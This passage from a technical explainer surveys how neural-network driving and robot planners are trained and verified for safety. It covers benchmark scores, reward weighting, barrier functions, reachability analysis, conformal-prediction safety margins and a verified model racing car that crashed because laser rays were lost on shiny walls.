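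$$\max\big(0,\ \gamma-(r_i-r_j)\big)$$

which disappears once the riskier point's value is higher by at least the margin $\gamma$.

The risk map affects the path only indirectly, because the network produces both from the same internal representation of the surroundings. Nothing checks the finished path against the map, so DRiF can plan a path through a point that it rates as highly risky.

Tian and colleagues tested DRiF on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 routes in the driving simulator CARLA. The planner drives each route itself, so its mistakes affect the situations that follow. The driving score combines progress along the route with deductions for collisions and other infractions. Tian and colleagues also counted the routes with at least one collision:

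| Planner | Driving score | Routes with a collision | Collisions per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++, one frame | 84.41 | 45 | 2.71 |
| DRiF, one frame | 85.21 | 56 | 2.86 |
| TransFuser++, four frames | 85.65 | 50 | 2.76 |
| DRiF, four frames | 88.78 | 35 | 1.96 |
| PDM-Lite, which receives the exact state of the simulation | 97.02 | 8 | 0.35 |

With four frames of sensor data, DRiF collided on 15 fewer routes than TransFuser++, the best of the earlier planners in the comparison. If the routes were independent samples, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 7 per cent of the time. With one frame, DRiF collided on 11 more routes than TransFuser++ but had a higher driving score, so a better score on Bench2Drive doesn't necessarily mean fewer collisions.

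### A reward that can favour the riskier path

EMPlan chooses among 256 candidate paths. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, first train it on human driving and on the scores of the NAVSIM benchmark. In a second stage, a program calculates a reward for each candidate and sorts the candidates that resemble human driving into desirable, undesirable and intermediate ones. Training then makes EMPlan more likely to choose the desirable paths and less likely to choose the undesirable ones. The reward is

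$$R = 0.1\ln S_{\text{im}} + 0.5\ln \text{NC} + 0.5\ln \text{DAC} + \ln\frac{5\,\text{EP}+5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

where $S_{\text{im}}$ measures how human the path looks and the other scores are those of NAVSIM: no collision, drivable area, progress, time to collision and comfort. The logarithms make the reward fall steeply as the collision score approaches zero, so good progress can't make up for a near-certain collision.

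EMPlan can choose a moderately risky path over a safer one that makes less progress. Suppose one path makes full progress with predicted scores of 0.8 for both collision and time to collision, and another makes half the progress with perfect scores for both. If the paths are otherwise equal, the first has a reward of −0.20 and the second −0.23, so EMPlan chooses the first. NAVSIM's formula scores the safer path higher, at 0.79 to 0.73. The difference comes from the weight of 0.5, which has the same effect as replacing the collision score with its square root, so that a score of 0.8 counts as 0.89.

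### What the NAVSIM scores measure

The second stage raised EMPlan's overall NAVSIM score from 88.3 to 89.6. In the table below, the last planner's figures come from *READ* (2026), another method that trains planners with a risk map, and the rest come from Chen and colleagues.

| Planner | No collision | Progress | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 100.0 | 87.5 | 94.8 |
| PDM-Closed, which follows fixed rules | 94.6 | 89.9 | 89.1 |
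| TransFuser, which imitates humans | 97.7 | 79.2 | 84.0 |
| Hydra-MDP | 98.3 | 78.7 | 86.5 |
| WoTE | 98.5 | 81.9 | 88.3 |
| EMPlan | 98.4 | 84.2 | 89.6 |
| Drive-JEPA with READ | 99.0 | 83.8 | 90.0 |

The progress score compares the distance a car covers with an estimate of the most it could safely cover. *RiSE-Drive* (2026) explains that this estimate comes from PDM-Closed, which makes more progress than human drivers and has by far the most collisions. Hydra-MDP, which learns from rule-based scores as well as from human driving, has fewer collisions than TransFuser but makes slightly less progress. Chen and colleagues attribute much of the safety of Hydra-MDP and WoTE to excessive caution, and show a U-turn at which both stop. Drive-JEPA with READ has fewer collisions than either and makes more progress, so there are ways to reduce collisions other than more caution.

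EMPlan scores higher overall than WoTE because it makes more progress and stays on the road more often, not because it has fewer collisions. Its collision score is 0.1 points lower, a difference of 12 to 24 scenes in a test of about 12,000.

None of these scores measures clearance. A car that passes a cyclist on a parallel course 10 centimetres away can get full marks for both collision and time to collision, because it has not collided and isn't about to. NAVSIM's second version adds multipliers for driving direction and traffic lights, according to *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026), but still averages time to collision with progress and comfort.

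### A high score is not a proof

Each NAVSIM scene tests a planner on one combination of distances, speeds and road users, whereas a property over an input region covers every combination within stated ranges. Suppose a planner fails only when each of five quantities, such as the gap and the two speeds, lies within a particular hundredth of its range. If scenes were spread evenly over the ranges, the planner would fail in only one in ten billion. A test with 12,000 scenes would almost certainly miss the fault, while a verifier that covered the whole region could not declare the planner safe.

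Such a rare fault can still matter, because traffic isn't spread evenly and a car may spend several seconds in a situation that the test set lacks. The first highway network of Prebet and colleagues passed every ordinary test drive, but with weak brakes it crashed almost every time the car ahead made an emergency stop.

Even a perfect score would set only a loose upper limit on a planner's collision rate. After 12,000 scenes without a collision, the true rate could still be as high as one collision in 4,000 scenes, at 95 per cent confidence. Each scene lasts four seconds, so that rate would mean one collision every 4.4 hours if ordinary driving consisted of such scenes.

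Results can also differ greatly between benchmarks. In *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026), Diffusion Planner scores 97.95 for avoiding collisions on NAVSIM but averages only 26.16 per cent across the driving skills that Bench2Drive tests. A planner can fail a route for reasons other than collisions, so the two figures don't measure the same thing. But the five planners tested on both benchmarks ranked in the same order.

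*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, concludes that most public work on such planners reports better test results and not formal guarantees.

### Turning a formula into a penalty

To turn a formula in signal temporal logic into a penalty, a training program can penalise a path by the amount its score falls below zero. Take the stationary car whose enlarged outline extends from 27.5 to 36.5 metres ahead and 2.5 metres to either side. A waypoint at $(x, y)$ scores

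$$\max(27.5-x,\ \ x-36.5,\ -2.5-y,\ \ y-2.5)$$

A waypoint 30 metres ahead and 2 metres to the left (left is positive) scores −0.5, so the penalty is 0.5. Training then moves the waypoint further left, because the comparison for the left side is the closest to being true. The other three comparisons have no influence, so the penalty doesn't train the network to stop short of the obstacle, even if stopping would be better.

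Researchers call such translations differentiable logics. Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues (2024), in *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*, tried one on a small robot car that follows a Lego track. They trained a network with 234,136 parameters on 385 images to find the centre of the track. The requirement concerned robustness rather than distance, in that a slight change to the pixels must not move the computed centre by more than a set amount. For each training image, a program searched for the change that most violated this requirement and added a penalty for it.

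The network trained with this penalty satisfied the requirement far more often than one trained on the images alone. But Bukhari and colleagues could not prove the requirement for either network:

- α,β-CROWN was unsuitable without modification, because the network outputs coordinates and not a category.
- Reluplex and BaB did not support some of the network's operations, and nnenum stopped with an error.
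- ERAN ran but returned "unknown".
- NNV produced bounds too loose to be useful. The images are 112 pixels wide, and for pixel changes of 0.001 it could only place the centre between pixels 9 and 107 for the ordinary network, and between 8 and 107 for the one trained with the formula. For changes of 0.01, the bounds covered the whole image.

The loose bounds show that a penalty on individual violations need not make a network easier to verify. The networks may still behave well, because NNV over-approximates. Size alone doesn't explain the verification failure, since α,β-CROWN has proved properties of an image classifier about 600 times as large, though some of those properties allowed only a single pixel to change.

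### Training on sets of states

Set-based training includes the verifier's bounds in the penalty. For gaps of 20 to 30 metres, the planner with two neurons always leaves at least 10 metres, so under a rule that requires 5, training on single states gives no penalty. Interval propagation guarantees only 0 metres for the same planner, so set-based training penalises the 5-metre shortfall. The program can remove this penalty by adjusting the weights or by splitting the range at 25 metres.

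Vlantis, Bridgeman and Zavlanos (2021), in *Failing with Grace*, apply this idea to a robot moving among fixed obstacles. They first train a network on safe example paths, then divide the robot's possible states into cells. For each cell, a program computes a set containing every state the robot can reach next. The penalty grows with the overlap between this set and the unsafe states. The program splits cells further where the overlap is large, so it spends little time on open areas.

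Training doesn't always remove every overlap. The proof comes from the sets computed for the finished network. These show where the robot is certainly safe and, elsewhere, give an upper limit on how far it could intrude into the unsafe states. Vlantis and colleagues regard a known limit as better than no guarantee. The method requires a known map and model of the robot's motion, and they tested it only in simulation.

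Training on sets can also make a network much faster to verify, as the two controllers in the navigation benchmark showed.

### One network for each manoeuvre

For some tasks, no amount of training can make an ordinary neural network safe. Suppose a car approaches a junction to turn left, and an oncoming car will occupy the crossing area from second 14 to second 16. From some starting points the planner goes first, and the car is past the crossing area by second 15. From others it waits, and the car is still short of the area at that time. The network's output changes continuously with its input, so the car's position at second 15 changes continuously with its starting point. From some starting point in between, the car must therefore be in the crossing area at the same time as the oncoming car.

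More training can narrow the range of starting positions that lead to collisions without eliminating it, which makes the remaining ones harder to find. Researchers demonstrated this in 2022 with a small neural network that plans left turns. They simulated up to a million starting positions from a range 10 centimetres wide and found collisions.

They then replaced the network with four. One chooses between stopping, yielding and going first, and each of the other three carries out one of these manoeuvres. Each has two layers of ten neurons. The first network can switch directly from one manoeuvre to another, so the car no longer has to pass through the dangerous middle course.

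To verify the new planner, a program first computes bounds on the output of the choosing network to find which manoeuvres the network might select. It then computes the reachable set for each one. In one test the car started 64.05 to 64.35 metres before the junction at about 10.5 m/s, fast enough to clear the crossing area half a second before the oncoming car arrived. The network might have selected any of the three manoeuvres, and none of their reachable sets overlapped with the oncoming car's time in the crossing area. The planner was also safe in a second test, in which it updated its prediction of the oncoming car several times.

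These proofs assume that the oncoming car arrives within the predicted period, and that new predictions only narrow that period. They also cover only very small sets of starting conditions, with positions spanning 30 centimetres and speeds varying by 0.01 m/s. The researchers also studied a car merging in front of or behind a lorry. In that case, the calculation for a single network stopped because its error grew too large.

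DrivoR can make similar jumps because it selects one of 64 separate candidates, but this doesn't ensure that the chosen candidate is safe.

### Learning a motion and its barrier together

A barrier function normally has to fit an existing controller. Binny, Anand and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Stable Neural Network Dynamical Systems for Robot Motion Planning*, train both at once, for robot arms that learn a movement from demonstrations. Their method, S²-NNDS, uses one network that gives a velocity $f(x)$ for every position $x$, and another that computes a barrier value $B(x)$. A third network shows that the motion settles at its goal. The robot never touches an obstacle if three conditions hold everywhere:

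- $B \le 0$ at every permitted start.
- $B > 0$ inside every obstacle.
- $\nabla B(x)\cdot f(x) \le 0$ wherever $B$ is close to zero, so that the motion cannot carry the robot from negative to positive values.

Training penalises violations at sampled positions. A program then looks for further violations, adds them to the samples and repeats the training until it finds no more.

The final check is a statistical test of the conditions at new random positions. If none of the tested positions violates a condition, 459 of them are enough to conclude, with at least 99 per cent confidence, that the conditions hold at 99 per cent or more of all positions.

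This is much weaker than saying that 99 per cent of movements are safe. The two-dimensional tasks take place in a square with sides of 2 units, so 1 per cent of its area equals a patch of 0.2 by 0.2 units. If that patch lay on the boundary between the safe region and an obstacle, movements could pass through it, and every one that did might end in a collision.

Binny and colleagues tested S²-NNDS on eight handwriting shapes, a three-dimensional movement and a real robot arm. An older method, ABC-DS, uses polynomials instead of networks and gives an absolute guarantee that the motion reaches its goal. S²-NNDS gives a weaker guarantee, but it left the robot a larger safe area in three of four comparisons. In two of the eight shapes, the demonstrations themselves ran into an obstacle. S²-NNDS learned to go around it, while ABC-DS found no satisfactory motion. Both methods handle only fixed obstacles.

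### Networks with safety built in

*BarrierNet* (2021) makes a barrier filter the last layer of the network. Training adjusts the earlier layers with the filter in place, so the network learns how early to start braking while the filter enforces the headway. In simulated merging traffic with a required headway of 1.8 seconds, only the networks with this layer always maintained it. The safety proof relies on the last layer and needs the same assumptions as any barrier filter, including that a permitted command always exists.

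Sun and Shoukry, two of the researchers behind the 2018 study of robots with laser scanners, restrict the weights instead. In *Provably Correct Training of Neural Network Controllers Using Reachability Analysis* (2021), Sun and Shoukry start from the fact that a ReLU network is a collection of linear controllers, each responsible for one region of states. Their method has four steps:

1. Divide the robot's states into cells, and the coefficients of all permitted linear controllers into boxes.
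2. For each cell and each box, compute a set that contains every state the robot could reach in the next time step.
3. Mark a cell as unsafe if every box might lead from it to an obstacle or to another unsafe cell, and repeat until no new cells turn up.
4. Train a small network for each remaining cell, then change the weights of its last layer as little as possible so that all its linear controllers lie in a box that keeps the robot in safe cells.

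The fourth step changes the weights so that the proof applies to the trained network. For example, suppose the car that chooses its own speed, from the discussion of invariants, has controllers of the form $v = b - kp$, where $p$ is the distance to the wall. The car chooses a speed every half second, so its next position is $(1-0.5k)\,p + 0.5b$. This is positive for every positive $p$ if $k$ and $b$ both lie between 1 and 2. If training produces $k = 3$ and $b = 3$, the unsafe controller from that discussion, the method changes both values to 2, which gives the safe one.

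For a simulated wheeled robot, Sun and Shoukry used 552 cells and 160 boxes. Of the 552 cells, 400 were safe and had a route to the goal. Each network had only four hidden neurons. The whole process, including collecting the training data, took about 16 minutes. They also trained ordinary networks with up to three layers of 128 neurons on the same data, and for each one they found starting points from which it was unsafe.

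The guarantee has no time limit, but it doesn't ensure that the robot reaches the goal. A robot that circled forever within the safe cells would satisfy it. The simulated robot did reach the goal in all the runs that Sun and Shoukry show, but proving that it always does requires a separate check of each small network. Vlantis and colleagues also object that the method treats the robot as a point, needs enough suitable training data, and can produce abrupt changes of motion at the borders between cells.

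The number of cells also grows quickly with the number of quantities in the state. In a simple test system, a state with two quantities required 69 cells and one with ten required 17,664. Working out the possible moves between those cells took 2.7 hours. The map has to stay fixed, because moving an obstacle changes which cells are safe.

Sun and Shoukry also trained a network for a small robot car, and the training allowed for a limited error in the model of the car's motion. The car drove several laps of a track without colliding. A motion-capture system outside the car measured its position, so the test did not depend on the car's own sensors.

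## When obstacles are not where the planner thinks they are

A car on the road has only its own sensors, unlike Sun and Shoukry's robot car, which relied on a motion-capture system. Every clearance in a proof or runtime check is therefore the distance to an obstacle's position as estimated from the sensor data or predicted by a network. If a cyclist is half a metre closer to the path than estimated or predicted, a calculated clearance of 2 metres is actually 1.5 metres.

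### Which errors a margin can cover

A planner can misplace an obstacle, forecast its movement wrongly or miss it altogether. A wider margin covers a wrong position or forecast if the size of the error has a known limit. If the obstacle is at most $C$ metres from where the planner assumes, a path that stays at least $\Delta + C$ metres from the assumed position stays at least $\Delta$ metres from the real one. Position and forecast errors can add up, so with a required clearance of 2 metres, a position error of up to 0.1 metres and a forecast error of up to 0.8 metres, the planner has to stay at least 2.9 metres from the predicted position.

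A safety margin doesn't help with an undetected obstacle, because the planner has no obstacle position to add the margin to. A proof over a region of camera inputs doesn't help either if the region excludes the kind of image in which the network fails to detect a pedestrian.

Forecast errors are hard to limit because people can change their minds. Pek and Althoff avoid the problem by having the planner keep clear of every position that others can lawfully reach, but these positions soon cover much of the road. A statistical margin can be smaller because it covers what people do in most cases instead of everything they could do.

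### Taking the margin from recorded errors

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns past errors into such a margin. Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, applied it to planning among pedestrians:

1. Record how people move in many separate scenes, and keep some of these scenes out of the predictor's training.
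2. Run the predictor on the scenes kept back, and measure how far each forecast was from the person's true position.
3. Sort these errors from smallest to largest and take the $p$-th smallest as the margin $C$.
4. Plan a path that stays at least $\Delta + C$ from every predicted position.

For $K$ recorded errors and a permitted failure probability $\delta$, the rank is

$$p = \lceil (K+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$$

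where the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose an engineer has 99 errors of forecasts two seconds ahead and wants the margin to hold in 95 per cent of cases. Then $p$ is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the margin is the 95th smallest error. If that error is 0.8 metres and the rule requires 2 metres, the planner keeps 2.8 metres from the predicted position.

The method works because a new error from the same conditions, ranked by size with the 99 recorded errors, is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. In 95 of those places, it is no larger than the 95th smallest recorded error. This is true however the predictor works, so the method applies to neural networks of any size, though a poor predictor results in a wide margin.

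The 95 per cent is an average over many repetitions of the whole procedure, including the recording of errors. A single set of 99 errors may happen to contain few large ones. In about one set in twenty, the resulting margin covers less than 91 per cent of new cases. With 999 errors per set, the 91 per cent rises to about 94 per cent.

Pedestrians the car missed can drop out of the calculation unnoticed, because the recordings may contain only people it detected. An engineer who labels the recordings by hand can enter each missed person as an infinite error. Five such entries among the 99 make the margin infinite. With four or fewer it stays finite, although four use up most of the 5 per cent allowance.

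### The cost of covering a whole path

A margin that holds with 95 per cent probability at one time step may fail much more often over a path of 30 steps. Lindemann and colleagues therefore divide the permitted failure probability by the number of steps. If the total is 5 per cent over 30 steps, the margin may fail at each step with a probability of 1 in 600. With only 99 errors available, the formula would then use the 100th smallest, which does not exist, so the margin is infinite. The table shows how many scenes an engineer needs for a finite margin at 95 per cent.

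| Time steps covered | Fewest scenes for a finite margin |
|---|---|
| 1 | 19 |
| 5 | 99 |
| 8 | 159 |
| 30 | 599 |
| 60 | 1,199 |

With these minimum numbers, the margin at each step equals the largest error recorded for that step.

In one test, Lindemann and colleagues had a robot move among three simulated pedestrians for 20 steps. They calculated the margins from 2,000 scenes and checked them on 500 others. The margins held at every step in 498 scenes, more than the 475 needed for 95 per cent. The margins were wider than necessary because dividing the allowed failure probability among the steps allows for the worst case, in which failures at different steps never occur in the same scene. In practice, a pedestrian who is far from the forecast at one step is usually still far from it at the next.

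Lindemann and colleagues' other test, in the simulator CARLA, used a car at a junction with four pedestrians. The car broke the distance rule in one of 100 drives. Each drive lasted 60 steps, but they had too few recordings to calculate the margins for more than 30. They also allowed the planner to violate the required distance when it found no other solution, and used the smallest margin where the calculation gave different ones for the same forecast length. The theorem does not cover these changes, so the result is encouraging but doesn't confirm the guarantee.

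An engineer who records only the largest forecast error in each scene does not have to divide the probability. The 95th smallest of 99 such errors covers the whole path, but the planner must then use it as the margin at every moment. If forecasts are typically 1.5 metres off after four seconds, the planner must also keep an extra 1.5 metres from a pedestrian's predicted position half a second ahead, when the forecast is still accurate. The engineer can reduce this excess by dividing each error by the typical error for that moment before taking the largest.

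### When the car changes what others do

Conformal prediction requires the recorded errors and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent recordings from the same conditions satisfy this, but recordings from dry streets do not when the new drive is on ice. *When Environments Shift* (2026) proposes a robust version of the method for planners that encounter conditions different from those in their data.

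The car's own driving can also break the assumption. A pedestrian who would cross in front of a slow car may wait for a fast one. When an engineer adds a margin, the car takes different paths, so people respond differently and the recorded errors no longer describe their behaviour. Lindemann and colleagues assumed that the car does not influence anyone, which they consider approximately true for a cautious car.

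*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation in which a pedestrian moves away from a nearby car, while the predictor assumes that the pedestrian ignores it. A margin calculated once, from data without this reaction, was supposed to contain the pedestrian's path in 90 per cent of runs, but it contained the path in almost none. A path outside the margin does not imply a collision, since the pedestrian was moving away from the car.

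Their remedy starts with a margin large enough to be safe however people react, and reduces it in rounds. In each round the vehicle drives with the current margin $r$, and a program calculates from the new errors the margin $q$ that would have been enough. The next margin lies between the two, because a smaller margin will change the vehicle's path and therefore other people's behaviour. If a change of one metre in the margin can shift the others' paths by at most $\kappa$ metres, the next margin is

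$$r_{\text{new}} = \frac{q+\kappa r}{1+\kappa} \qquad \text{when } q \le r$$

In a simulation with one drone flying among five others, the first margin was 8 metres, the errors required a margin of 1.31 metres, and $\kappa$ was 0.6. The next margin was therefore (1.31 + 0.6 × 8)/1.6 = 3.82 metres. By the fifth round the margin had fallen to 1.02 metres, and it still contained the other drones' paths in more than 90 per cent of runs.

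The guarantee depends on knowing $\kappa$, which is difficult when the obstacles are people. If the car approaches slightly faster, a pedestrian may wait instead of crossing, which shifts their path by several metres at once. No useful limit exists in such a case. The proof that the margins eventually settle also requires $\kappa$ below one third, so it does not apply to the drone simulation, although the safety proof does.

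Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, also recalculate the margin in rounds, but without a limit on how strongly others react, so their guarantee applies only once the margin has settled. They tested the method on simulated vehicles whose paths crossed. In the two-vehicle test, only one vehicle used a margin, which was allowed to fail in 15 per cent of forecasts. In the three-vehicle test, all three used margins, which were allowed to fail in 10 per cent.

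| Vehicles and method | Forecasts outside the margin | Runs with a collision | Runs that reached the goal safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, no margin | – | 43% | 57% |
| Two, margin calculated once | 0.3% | 0% | 90.5% |
| Two, margin recalculated | 12.4% | 0.5% | 96.5% |
| Two, margin recalculated and predictor retrained | 4.1% | 1.5% | 97% |
| Three, no margin | – | 35.2% | 24.5% |
| Three, margin calculated once | 40.4% | 2.3% | 88.5% |
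| Three, margin recalculated | 11.0% | 1% | 87.5% |
| Three, margin recalculated and predictor retrained | 7.1% | 0% | 97% |

With two vehicles, the margin calculated once was much too wide, and the vehicles sometimes blocked each other. With three, it was much too narrow and failed four times as often as permitted. An engineer who ignores how other vehicles react therefore cannot assume that the error will be on the safe side. Recalculating the margin helped in both cases, but with three vehicles it still failed slightly too often unless the predictor was retrained as well. The three-vehicle margin also began to change again when Binny and Dixit ran more rounds. The small differences in collisions between the methods with margins mean little, because 1.5 per cent of the 200 two-vehicle runs is only three runs.

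### Adjusting the margin during the drive

Adaptive conformal prediction needs no recordings made in advance. Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, calculate the margin from the latest forecast errors and correct it after every step:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \delta_t + \gamma(\delta - e_t)$$

Here $\delta$ is the failure rate the engineer wants, $\delta_t$ is the value the program currently uses to choose the margin, and $e_t$ is 1 if the last margin was too small (a failure) and 0 otherwise. $\gamma$ sets how fast $\delta_t$ adjusts. Suppose $\delta$ and $\gamma$ are both 0.05. Each failure lowers $\delta_t$ by 0.0475, which widens the margin, and each success raises $\delta_t$ by 0.0025. Nineteen successes therefore offset one failure, so in the long run about one margin in twenty is too small.

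This guarantee holds even if people change their behaviour in response to the car, but it is weaker because it covers only the average over time. The margin shrinks during a quiet stretch, so it may be too small when a pedestrian suddenly steps off the kerb. If such movements occur in one time step in twenty, the margin could fail at every one of them and still hold 95 per cent of the time. The guarantee also covers forecasts only one step ahead, and requires the planner to find a permitted path at every step.

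That last condition often failed in simulations of a drone dodging a thrown frisbee. With a target failure rate of 2.5 per cent, the planner found permitted paths in 83.8 per cent of 1,000 runs, and avoided the frisbee in 99.2 per cent of those. A planner that estimated errors with an extended Kalman filter, a standard method, found permitted paths in 97.1 per cent of runs and avoided the frisbee in all of those. The adaptive margin let the drone pass closer to the frisbee, but Dixit and colleagues say that sudden changes in the margin's size can leave the planner without a permitted path. They suggest adding a backup controller.

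### What tests without a failure show

Conformal prediction can also assess a vehicle's whole motion. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (Xu, Serry and colleagues, 2025) uses it for a controller that follows a fixed path among fixed obstacles. The method works backwards from the target area, computing for each time step a set of states from which some permitted command takes the car into the next step's set, despite any disturbance within a stated limit. A car in the initial set can therefore always reach the target safely if it chooses the right commands.

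Small neural networks, one per time step, learn to choose the commands. Training rewards commands that take the car towards the centre of the next set. This does not guarantee that a network will pick a safe command, and Xu and colleagues consider closed-loop verification impractical over so many steps. (Nath and colleagues did verify 100 steps, but for a controller with only 16 neurons.) Xu and colleagues instead simulated 1,000 drives from each of three starting areas, with random disturbances. In every drive the car stayed clear of the obstacles and reached the target.

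For each drive, Xu and colleagues added up the distances by which the car left a safe area around its path. All 1,000 totals were zero. For a probability of 99.9 per cent, the conformal formula selects the largest total, which is zero. They conclude that a new drive will be safe "at 99.9% confidence".

An older rule gives a more cautious figure. If a system fails with probability $q$ in each trial, the probability of no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-q)^n$, which is about 5 per cent when $q = 3/n$. After $n$ trials without a failure, an engineer can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. For 1,000 drives without a failure, the limit is about 0.3 per cent, so at the same confidence level at least 99.7 per cent of drives are safe.

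The figures differ because the conformal figure averages over all the sets of 1,000 drives that could have occurred, including sets with failures, so it does not limit the failure rate of the one controller that passed. A controller that fails in 0.2 per cent of drives would still complete 1,000 without a failure about one time in seven. The drone path that led to seven collisions in a million simulations would almost certainly pass the same test.

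By the $3/n$ rule, a company would need about 3 million hours of driving without a fatal accident to show that a car has fewer than one per million hours. Any failure during testing raises the limit on the failure rate. The single violation in Lindemann and colleagues' 100 drives gives a limit of 4.7 per cent, just inside their 5 per cent target.

Both calculations assume that future drives resemble the tests. Prebet and colleagues' first highway network completed 1,000 drives without a crash, which puts an upper bound of 0.3 per cent on its crash rate in ordinary traffic. That bound does not apply to drives behind a car that makes emergency stops. The disturbances in Xu and colleagues' tests were random and independent at each step, so their result does not cover a steady crosswind. Their result also assumes that the car's exact position is always known.

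### A verified racing car in a real corridor

*Case Study* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2020) compared proofs with the behaviour of a real vehicle that used its own sensor. The vehicle was an F1/10 car, a model racing car about a tenth of full size, with a laser scanner (LiDAR) that has 1,081 rays. Ten times a second, a neural network received the distances along some of these rays and chose a steering angle. The throttle stayed constant, and the car reached about 2.4 m/s.

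The property to verify was that the car, starting anywhere in a 20-centimetre range in the middle of a corridor, never comes within 0.3 metres of a wall during seven seconds, long enough to take one right-angled turn. The scanner's rays turned with the car, whereas Sun and colleagues had assumed a scanner that always faces the same way. Near a corner, a small change in position or heading can change which wall a ray hits. The verifier has to follow every possible combination of rays and walls, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of rays.

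The verifier, Verisig, therefore handled only a small part of a scan. Ivanov and colleagues trained 12 networks that used 21 rays, each with two layers of 64 or 128 neurons, and Verisig proved ten of them safe. It had to split the range of starting positions into pieces 2 or 5 millimetres wide, and each piece took an average of 1 to 6.5 hours. With 41 rays, it nearly completed a proof for one network, but two of the 100 pieces were still unfinished after 24 hours. It proved nothing with 61 rays. Verisig spent only about a tenth of the computing time on the networks and most of the rest on the motion of the car and the geometry of the rays.

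Ivanov and colleagues then tested the 12 networks on the real car in a corridor with the same dimensions as the modeled one. Each network drove the car ten times with most reflective surfaces covered, then ten times in the unchanged corridor. A run counted as safe if the car did not hit a wall.

| Networks | Safe runs, reflective surfaces covered | Safe runs, corridor unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Ten with a proof | 90 of 100 | 64 of 100 |
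| Two without a proof | 19 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| All twelve | 109 of 120 | 72 of 120 |

In the covered corridor, the two networks without a proof did as well as those with one. The runs there therefore don't show that networks with a proof are safer, although the model predicted most of the runs and Ivanov and colleagues see a strong correlation between verification and safe driving. In the unchanged corridor, one network with a proof hit a wall in all ten runs.

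How easily Verisig could prove a network safe was a better predictor of how safely it drove. Networks that needed only 5-millimetre pieces completed 52 of 70 runs safely in the unchanged corridor, while those that needed 2-millimetre pieces completed 12 of 30. Ivanov and colleagues regard the need for smaller pieces as a sign that a network reacts strongly to small changes in its inputs. The training algorithm may also explain the difference, because all six networks trained with the newer of the two algorithms needed only the larger pieces.

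Reflected laser rays caused the crashes. When a ray bounces off a shiny surface and does not return to the scanner, the car receives the same reading as for open space. The model used in the proofs did not include these false readings, although it predicted more than 90 per cent of the returning rays to within 5 centimetres. A small margin can absorb errors of that size, but it cannot protect the car when a wall is missing from the scan.

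Ivanov and colleagues reproduced the problem in simulation by removing five rays near the corner. Four networks that Verisig had proved safe then completed between 24 and 83 per cent of their runs safely. Training with the available algorithms did not produce a network that could cope with these faults. The researchers suggest trying networks with a memory of earlier scans, which could help the car predict where a wall should be when rays are missing.
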